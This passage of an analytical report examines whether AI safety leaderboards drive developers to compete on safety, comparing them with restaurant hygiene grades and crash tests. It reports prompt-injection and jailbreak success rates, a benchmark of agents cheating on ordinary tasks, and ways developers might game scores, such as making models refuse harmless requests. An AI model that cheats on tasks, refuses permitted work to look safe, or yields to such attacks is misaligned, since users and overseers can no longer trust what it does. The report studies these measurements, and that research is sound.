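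In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have influenced restaurants in neighbouring counties. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, because the decline began years before the cards were introduced.

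Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. It is still likely that diners used the cards and that scores rose in response, but much less certain that the food became safer. Better scores on an AI safety leaderboard would raise the same doubt, and there is no equivalent of hospital admissions data to check them against.

*Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a later project in San Francisco that added restaurants' hygiene scores to the review website Yelp. The scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were then less likely to earn a second one. Because the warning depended on a fixed score, this is evidence about the effect of low grades, not of close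 rivals.

### Crash tests

Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars and rates their safety in stars, published its first results in February 1997. It had tested seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, four others earned two, and the popular Rover 100 earned one. Roger King, speaking for the British motor industry, said the tests "have been designed on purpose so that cars fail them", as The Independent's *Nice car* reported. Manufacturers insisted that no car could earn four stars.

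Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months after the first results, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. A carmaker can hardly design a new car in five months, so Volvo had probably done most of the design work before it saw those results. The rating showed that four stars were possible and gave Volvo publicity for a car that was already safe.

Renault is a better example of a company that changed course. Disappointed by the three stars its Laguna received, it made safety a priority, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. Its next Mégane earned four stars, and when Euro NCAP raised the maximum to five, the second-generation Laguna was the first car to earn five. However, Renault's original grade was middling, not the lowest.

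The car in last place, the Rover 100, did not improve. Rover soon withdrew it from sale because the results had put off so many buyers, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. The public still benefited, since fewer people bought an unsafe car. A ranking can therefore help by driving customers away from the competitor in last place, even if that competitor does not improve.

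These examples describe individual companies, without a comparison group. Evo repeats Euro NCAP's statement that drivers are twice as likely to walk away from a crash as they were in 1997, but new laws and technology would have made cars safer even without the ratings.

Euro NCAP also tested how badly each car would injure a pedestrian, which gives a rough comparison within the programme. None of the first seven cars scored more than two points. Years later, when manufacturers were congratulating Euro NCAP on its achievements, the European Commission called the manufacturers' response on pedestrian protection "very poor". Less than 7% of the cars tested had earned three stars for it, and only one had earned four. The Commission expected improvement only when new legislation came into force.

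The same testers rated the same carmakers on both kinds of protection, and the carmakers improved protection for the people who buy and ride in cars much more than for the people cars hit. Customers' self-interest may not fully explain the difference, because pedestrian protection may also have been harder to engineer. But the difference fits the problem described earlier, that a company has less reason to prevent harm to people who do not pay it.

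### A ranking without customers

Government aid agencies do not sell anything, so they cannot lose sales over a bad grade. Since 2011 a small British campaign group, Publish What You Fund, has ranked them by how much information they publish about their spending. *A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) used data from 2006 to 2013 and more than 150 interviews to compare how open agencies were before and after the group added them to its Aid Transparency Index.

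Honig and Weaver concluded that the index changed the behaviour of some powerful donors, mainly by influencing senior people. Professional norms spread among them, agencies learned from one another, and officials felt pressure from their peers. This is the most encouraging precedent for AI safety leaderboards, because this kind of influence does not require customers who care about safety. The heads of AI developers also know one another and compete for the same staff.

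The index's effect on aid agencies may not carry over to AI developers. The index rates agencies on the data they publish, but an AI developer that publishes more about its safety work has not necessarily done more of it. A developer that delays a release to run more tests may also lose business, whereas an agency that is open about its spending is unlikely to give a rival an advantage. Honig and Weaver did find peer pressure, but they tested the effect of joining the index, so their result does not show whether donors respond more to a rival one place above them than to one at the top.

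### Higher scores without better work

American law schools at first denounced U.S. News & World Report's rankings. Applicants and employers used them anyway, so the schools began to focus on whatever would raise their position, even where the benefit to students was doubtful. As Sharkey and Bromley recount, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented this change in studies published in 2007 and 2009, drawing on interviews with administrators, employers and alumni. When an audience uses a ranking, organisations have a reason to manage their scores as well as to improve.

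In medicine, efforts to improve a public rating can harm patients. According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that public report cards on heart surgery had left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about their patients. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 sicker ones who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, it falls to 1%, although the surgeon is no better and the people who most need help have lost it. A rating can correct for how ill the patients are, but doctors may know more about a patient's chances than the correction takes into account.

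An AI developer could do something similar by making its model refuse every question about viruses, even a doctor's. The safety index from Artificial Analysis guards against this by also scoring whether a model answers harmless requests. A developer that keeps its riskiest models for internal use is harder to guard against, because no outside leaderboard tests those models.

Combining several tests into one grade can also hide a serious fault. In a recent crash test, the MG 3 kept four stars even though part of its seat failed, because it did well in other parts of the assessment. Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* called this a rare gap in the scoring and promised to change the rules. A safety leaderboard with the same gap could give a good grade to a developer with excellent documentation and one dangerous model. Requiring a minimum score on each important test would prevent this.

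### Whether AI developers face the same conditions

Organisations with low ratings seem most likely to improve when improvement is cheap, when customers act on the rating, and when regulators are also watching them. Each of these conditions holds only partly for AI developers.

AI developers also have cheap fixes, so a developer at the bottom might raise its grade quickly at first and then stall once only expensive measures were left. But these cheap fixes may do less good than those available to factories. Fixing a leak reduces a factory's pollution immediately, while a whistleblower policy makes a model safer only if an employee later reports a problem and managers act on it.

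Diners act on hygiene grades because they would be the ones to fall ill. An AI developer's customers bear only some of the risks from its models. The public bears the rest, much as pedestrians bear risks from cars that other people chose to buy.

Customers also disagree about what they want from a model. A computer-security company may want one that explains how an attack works, while a school would prefer one that refuses. Leslie warned that grades might not work as well for American health insurers as they had for restaurants, because some people want the cheapest care and others the best, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). He also expected insurers to adapt to the criteria even where these were not ideal, which is a problem for AI too.

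Researchers should be able to measure whether customers respond to safety grades, as Jin and Leslie did for restaurants. They would need a developer's sales before and after it received a grade, and the sales of similar developers that had not yet received one. Without such figures, the restaurant findings are weak evidence that a low safety grade will lose a developer much business.

Regulation is now the most promising of the three conditions, at least in Europe and California, where large developers have legal duties. In the pollution study, if companies were in heavily regulated industries such as mining, chemicals and electricity, even unrated ones responded to their competitors' ratings. A safety leaderboard might likewise influence developers it does not yet cover, if they expected regulators to read it. But chemical companies had been subject to detailed rules for decades, while the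 rules for AI are new and some let each developer choose its own commitments.

American law also required polluters to report their emissions, with fines for false reports, so KLD and the researchers had comparable figures for every large factory. AI developers still choose much of what they disclose. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, had a similar choice after the county introduced voluntary grades in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, but the best A-grade restaurants posted less often than weaker A-grade restaurants, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. Treating nondisclosure as a bad sign will therefore sometimes penalize the best performers, although it will usually be accurate for the worst.

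## Whether closely ranked developers compete on safety

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and its fourth in July 2026, so there is a short record of how developers' safety grades change. The institute wants developers to compete on safety. It says commercial pressure may reward profits over safety, and it wants the index to counter this by creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

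Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places every time. They are also close rivals on capability, so if ranking close together on a safety leaderboard makes developers invest more in safety, the effect should appear in these three.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Institute's staff collect evidence on a list of indicators. The latest edition has 37, in six domains:

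- risk assessment: tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, and rewards for people who report flaws
- current harms: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks: how well the published framework identifies, measures and reduces risks
- existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
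- governance and accountability: the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- information sharing: what the company publishes about its models and incidents, and its stance on regulation

The evidence comes from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade in each domain. Each expert grades only the domains they know well and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a score for each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

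Reviewers grade each company against a fixed standard, so every company could earn an A, as with restaurant hygiene cards. A company that cares only about its grade can therefore ignore the companies ranked near it. But the Institute also lists the companies in order and announces changes in rank, which gives a competitive company a reason to try to move up.

The Institute cannot verify most of what companies report about themselves. It also leaves out some expensive work, such as protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

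### Four sets of scores

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* ranked Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. The two swapped places in the next edition, and OpenAI has ranked higher since.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Gap from first to second | Gap from first to third | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 42 | 7 |
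| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 33 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 37 | 7 |

All three scores rose in 2025, and the two followers gained on the leader in the second half of the year, as they might if the companies were competing. The scores then stopped rising, although the three companies were closer together than a year earlier.

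Much of the early rise came from changes to the index. Between the first two editions, the Institute rewrote the information sharing domain and moved lobbying out of it. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from D+ to A-, Google DeepMind's from D to B and OpenAI's from D- to B. Anthropic's rise in this domain accounts for at least 0.33 of the 0.51 points it gained overall. In December 2025 the Institute moved lobbying back. Google DeepMind, which reviewers criticised for lobbying against state laws, then fell from B to C on information sharing and rose from D to C- on governance.

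The panel changed as well, and only four people have served on it every time. If one of five reviewers in a domain gave a company a B and is replaced by someone who gives it a C, the company's score for that domain falls by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.03, even though the company has done nothing differently. OpenAI's overall score fell by about 0.03 between the last two editions, which was enough to lower its grade from C+ to C.

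The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the Institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, both on current harms.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ |
| Current harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D |
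| Governance and accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- |
| Information sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- |

If closely ranked developers compete on safety, the companies should have tried hardest where their scores were closest. In December 2025, the Institute gave their safety frameworks nearly identical scores of 2.65, 2.55 and 2.45. Over the next few months, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks, and both weakened their pledges to pause. Google DeepMind's score then fell by at least 0.15. Anthropic's grade rose to a B-, but an increase of 0.05 would have been enough. Google DeepMind made its largest gain in information sharing, where it had been furthest behind Anthropic.

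OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in July 2026 even though its grade had fallen from B to C+, and only because Anthropic's had fallen further. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of dangers. A table that listed only ranks would have shown OpenAI's rise to first place but not the drop in its grade.

OpenAI had led a domain before. In July 2025 it scored a B on current harms, ahead of Anthropic's B-, but by December it had dropped to a C-, below Google DeepMind. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of the results, attributes much of the general fall in current-harms scores to incidents involving ChatGPT. The Institute had also replaced two of the tests in that domain. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI competed to keep its lead.

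### What the leaders copied from each other

Grades combine too many things to show whether one company responded to another. Tracking individual practices from one edition to the next is more informative.

| Practice | Who did it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding people who report flaws in models | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by December 2024 | OpenAI also had an active programme by December 2025 |
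| Answering the Institute's survey | OpenAI, in mid-2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the next one |
| Publishing a whistleblower policy | OpenAI, by July 2025 | Anthropic had published one by July 2026, but Google DeepMind had not |
| Testing with human volunteers whether the flagship model helps people make biological weapons | Anthropic, by July 2025 | Neither rival copied it, and Anthropic did not repeat it for its next flagship |
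| Not training on users' conversations by default | Anthropic, by December 2024 | Neither rival copied it, and Anthropic gave it up in August 2025 |

The three practices that spread are fairly easy to adopt. The two that disappeared require a bigger sacrifice, since trials with volunteers take time and a company that doesn't train on users' conversations gives up useful data. Five practices are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that rivals copy each other's easy improvements and that a leader may abandon a more demanding one if no rival adopts it.

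Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblower policy is the best candidate for a change that the ranking caused. In July 2025 the Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two lower-ranked companies to publish their policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". Anthropic had promised to do so by December, and had published its policy by July 2026. OpenAI had published its own policy only after the press revealed that it had severely restricted what former employees could say about the company.

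Even here, closeness in rank does not explain who responded. When the Institute gave its advice, Anthropic had an A- for governance, far above OpenAI's C-, so it had no rival to catch. Google DeepMind, just behind OpenAI with a D, had more reason to copy the policy but did not publish one. California's law protecting employees who warn of serious danger, which took effect in January 2026, also gave any large developer a reason to improve its policy.

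Companies may have answered the 2025 surveys because a rival had done so, or because the form was shorter. The 2025 surveys had 34 questions, while the first had 85. OpenAI declined the first survey even though the Institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step for not taking part. Anthropic and Google DeepMind only pointed to what they had already published.

The companies themselves have provided little evidence on this question. None of the three replied when TIME asked for comment on the first results.

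### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its theory of how competition can improve safety a "race to the top". In this theory, when one developer adopts a safety practice and stays in business, its rivals can no longer dismiss the practice as unrealistic. Each rival's staff, customers and regulators ask why the company has not adopted it, and some rivals then do. The first developer loses whatever advantage the practice gave it and has to look for a new one.

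In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had attracted researchers to the company. He said he encouraged new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

Safety frameworks are a second example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the end of 2025. Governments can take some of the credit, because all six companies in the first edition of the index had promised to write a framework in commitments they signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The classifiers that several developers introduced in 2025 are a third example, and Anthropic announced its classifiers first.

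The theory applies whether or not scores are close, since a developer could copy a good practice from a rival far above or below it. But the practice has to be visible and somebody has to ask about it, which a safety leaderboard can help with. The Institute uses the same language as the theory. Its page on the December 2025 results features its president, Max Tegmark, discussing how to drive a "race to the top" among AI companies.

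The Institute's reviewers are much less optimistic about what has happened so far. In July 2026 the Institute concluded that competitor clauses encourage a collective race to the bottom. One developer's example can lead others to weaken safety as well as strengthen it, and Williams and Freund had already warned that rivals might use Anthropic's weaker pledge as an excuse.

A company also has to stay near the front of the capability race for rivals to follow its example. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought this risked an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, Anthropic could do more harm by making its rivals hurry than good by improving their safety practices. Anthropic's supporters would answer that the race would continue without it, with worse safety practices. Nobody can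 test either claim directly, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

The grades partly support the critics. The best grades on existential safety, the domain that covers the largest risks, were D+, D, D and D+ across the four editions. Developers followed one another's examples for 19 months, but none produced a plan for controlling very advanced AI that convinced the panel.

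### Comparing models instead of companies

Developers compete more openly on tests of models. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as the hardest to trick with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. The announcement included a chart comparing leading models on a test that Gray Swan, an AI security company, had built and run. A single attack succeeded about 5% of the time against Opus 4.5, and about 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

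This behaviour is consistent with close rivals competing on safety. They have a commercial reason to do so, because prompt injection harms the customer, whose agent might send private files to a stranger. The chart also showed that all the models were unsafe against a persistent attacker. When attackers could make 100 attempts, they succeeded 63% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 90% of the time against its rivals.

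Developers also choose which comparisons to publish in their own release documents. A developer that did badly on a safety comparison could leave it out, so these documents make the industry look more competitive on safety than it is. Outside leaderboards avoid this problem by testing every developer.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure how often an attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. Another measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Google released new models a day apart in November 2026, with very different results:

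| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so close competition on capability had not made the two developers' models equally safe. A slightly earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Google may have been improving, or the models may differ for other reasons. The tracker could eventually show whether a developer with a bad result improves on its next release, and whether it improves sooner when a close rival has a good result.

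Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. It finds new attacks through public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing who made them. In the competition that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% worked. Attacks that thousands of people are still inventing are much harder for a developer to prepare for than a fixed list of questions.

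But a small difference in break rates can give false comfort. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 50 attempts, a break rate of 1.4% gives an attacker a 51% chance of getting through, and 5.7% gives a 95% chance. With 200 attempts, the chances are 94% and almost 100%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from failure and developers can ban suspicious accounts. Still, the model that looks four times as safe on one attempt may hardly slow down an attacker who can spend an afternoon trying. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, instead ranks models by the cost of a reliable attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both withstood every attack FAR.AI tried.

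The newest leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, combines four public tests with one by Artificial Analysis that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when a user tries common tricks. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Its score is a weighted average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

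Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests extra weight because the harms are so serious, but this could encourage a competitive developer to make its model refuse too many harmless requests. Suppose that refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one third. If a developer made its model refuse 5 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 9 points more of the harmless ones, its score would still rise slightly. A developer one place behind a rival might accept a noticeably more annoying model for that higher score and a small gain in safety.

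A developer could also climb this table without making its model safer. Four of the five tests are public, so a developer could train on similar questions, and the model might learn the style of the test instead of the danger behind it. The developer could also block common tricks and leave unusual ones alone. The index does not yet cover some dangers, including harmful actions by agents. Some companies that build models, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, helped Artificial Analysis draw up the list of risks behind the index, but it does not name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as partners. In early December 2026 the index was only days old, so no one had had time to train a model in response to it.

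Different safety tests can also rank the same model very differently. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model on nearly all general capability benchmarks, but behind other leading models on safety. *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, ranked it second on standard safety benchmarks, with 88.06% of its responses counted as safe, compared with 91.59% for GPT-5.2. A developer that can advertise the more favorable result has less reason to improve the other.

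### When a safety score measures capability

A model can also rise on a safety leaderboard because it is better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
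2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models (the first principal component).
3. They checked how closely the models' order on each safety benchmark matched their order on capability.

The measure of agreement in the third step is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

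1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a test of truthfulness, the Spearman correlation with capability is 0.9. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on a test of resistance to tricks, it is 0.3. Capability alone predicts the truthfulness ranking almost exactly, so the truthfulness test adds little information about safety work.

Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety, including a popular test of truthfulness and tests of moral knowledge, correlated highly with general capability. Resistance to attacks designed to defeat safeguards correlated much less with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on tests of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in capability as progress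 on safety, and recommended that safety research concentrate on qualities that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate with general ability, because a model that tells fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But the same extra ability may also make the model more useful to criminals, and a truthfulness score would not measure that.

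Later results are more mixed. Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model, had poor safety results, whereas a strong correlation between capability and safety would have put it near the top. Artificial Analysis publishes charts of its safety scores against its capability scores, so readers can look for the pattern themselves. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that measures to make a model safer can reduce its accuracy. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that more capable models tend to do better on certain safety tests, because they compared different models, while Stanford HAI described the effect of adding safeguards to a single model.

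Together, these findings suggest that a close race on safety could give developers another reason to race on capability. Suppose a developer needs three more points on a safety index to pass its rival. It could gain them by spending $5 million on safety training, which would slightly lower its capability score. It could also gain them by spending $50 million more on a bigger model that it wanted to build anyway, which would raise its place on every capability leaderboard. The second option costs ten times as much, but customers will pay for the bigger model.

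The risk is greatest for tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, and lower for the attacks that Gray Swan collects. The AI Safety Index is partly exposed because its current-harms domain includes a benchmark that partly covers truthfulness, but most of the index's indicators concern company conduct. Leaderboard operators could reduce the problem by reporting how far each model scores above or below others of similar capability. If models at a certain level usually score 80 and one scores 86, its developer has probably done something beyond making it more capable. Operators should still publish the raw score, because a very capable model with average safeguards may be more dangerous than a weak one with poor safeguards.

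## Whether bottom-ranked developers give up on safety

Six of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index earned a D+ or worse. If the last-place claim holds for AI developers, companies with such grades should do less about safety after seeing them. One sign would be refusing to answer the index's survey, where a company can get credit for practices it has never published.

The table follows the six companies through the last two editions, using scores from the Future of Life Institute.

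| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | July 2025 survey | July 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6th, 1.10 (D) | 4th, 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Did not answer | Answered |
| Z.ai | 5th, 1.12 (D) | 5th, 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Answered | Answered |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8th, 0.98 (D-) | 6th, 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | Not graded | Did not answer |
| xAI | 4th, 1.17 (D) | 7th, 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Answered | Did not answer |
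| DeepSeek | 7th, 1.02 (D) | 8th, 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Did not answer | Did not answer |
| Mistral | Not graded | 9th, 0.33 (F) | – | Not graded | Did not answer |

Z.ai answered the 2025 survey under its old name, Zhipu AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded.

The changes in rank are misleading. Alibaba Cloud climbed two places although its score fell. Meta also climbed two places, to fourth. Its score rose, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the companies it overtook had all dropped below that.

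In December 2025 only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, less than the gap between any two of the top three. According to the proximity claim, such close scores should have given these five companies a strong incentive to compete, but by July four of them had lower scores.

The scores of companies that came last did not collapse afterwards. Meta came last in the first edition, in December 2024, and DeepSeek in July 2025, both with an F. By December 2025 both had a D. Alibaba Cloud came last in that edition, and its score then fell less than xAI's, Z.ai's or DeepSeek's. Some recovery is normal, because the worst score in a group usually reflects some bad luck, such as an unusually strict reviewer. DeepSeek's recovery also did not last. Still, the last-place claim predicts that a company's score will fall straight after it comes last, and of the three, only Alibaba Cloud's did.

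### What the six companies did

Meta did the most to improve. It ignored the July 2025 survey but answered the 2026 one. It also published a more detailed safety framework and added catastrophic risks to its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, even though the new framework dropped Meta's promise to stop development. Its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. Part of that gain was easy, since answering the survey is one of the ten things the grade measures.

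Other parts of Meta's record got worse. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and the Future of Life Institute criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined a reasonable whistleblower policy. There is also no evidence that the index caused the improvements. Meta may have improved because it was about to return to the front of the capability race with Muse Spark, and a company with a stronger model has more to test and more rules to satisfy.

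xAI moved in the other direction. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety documentation. It followed in August with a model card and a risk management framework, and by December it was the highest-ranked company outside the top three.

Seven months later, the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. It also did not answer the 2026 survey. But according to the Future of Life Institute, it was one of five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

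None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Z.ai, the most cooperative of them, answered both surveys, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risk. In July 2026 Z.ai still had an F in that domain, and reviewers called the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, but its models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers had expected. The Institute listed no progress for DeepSeek.

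Mistral, a French company, joined the index in July 2026 and ranked last. It had no full framework and weak benchmark results, and the reviewers thought its leaders consistently played down the dangers of advanced AI. The index had never graded Mistral before, so discouragement over earlier grades cannot explain its low grade.

### A longer record of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored developers out of 100 since 2023. It measures how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of their models. Much of this has little to do with safety, and disclosure is only one sign of safety investment. But the index covers several of the same companies and goes back further.

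| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, and scores rose by an average of 21 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company in both editions published something new, including Amazon and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which both scored far below average in 2023 but improved seven months later.

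The researchers had also made it easier for companies to raise their scores. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked each company for a report and discussed it with staff, so a company could gain points by answering questions.

The companies at the top and bottom in 2023 had changed places by 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the six developers that appeared in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six in 2023, but last and second-last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if ranking last made developers give up on safety.

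Most of the companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some decline was likely even if no company had become more secretive, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and made them stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. But stricter indicators do not easily explain why Mistral lost 37 points and Amazon only 2. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had once shared. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, no longer revealed how much computing power and energy it used for training.

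Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not send reports in 2025, so the researchers compiled them instead. Four of these companies were new to the index, but Anthropic and Mistral had sent reports the year before. Mistral's earlier score was in the fifties, close to the average, and Anthropic has led every edition of the AI Safety Index. Both evidently stopped sending reports for reasons other than ranking at the bottom.

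Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a very high one. This explanation resembles the Oxford students' dislike of coming last, but it is a guess based on five companies. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

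### Good company grades and weak safeguards

A company's grade can differ greatly from its models' test results. In July 2026 Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the safeguards of four leading models for FAR.AI. They tried 1,500 attacks to get help with five kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber). A computer assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an expert designed the other 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests about one kind of threat.

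| Model | Universal attacks among the 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among the 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs are estimated for an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for judging what an attack would really cost. The researchers also did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate enough to be dangerous. The differences between models are so large that neither limitation is likely to change how the models rank.

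xAI did badly on both leaderboards, but Google's results conflict. It ranked third on company practices, and its C+ for risk assessment matched the grades of Anthropic and OpenAI. There had been earlier signs of trouble with its models. In benchmark results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected in November, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 out of 1 on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. A developer can therefore rank well on documents and procedures while its models rank near the bottom.

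FAR.AI gave the developers its full report before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results did not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, because some successful attacks are less severe than others. He said the company was constantly working to improve its safeguards. xAI, by then part of the combined company SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment.

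Developers also differ in how they respond privately to reports of flaws. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that one developer had answered a report of a serious flaw with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap," while another had treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. He did not name either developer.

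xAI's later models seem to have improved, at least on one test. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, ranks models by how well they resist common attacks. Grok 4.5 entered that ranking at the bottom in August 2026, according to F5 Labs (2026). By November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* had Grok 4.7 High in third place with 93.31 points, behind two Anthropic models and just ahead of an OpenAI one. This is a remarkable recovery for a company that had supposedly given up. But F5 Labs uses different attacks from FAR.AI, and xAI may have had the improvements under way before either ranking appeared.

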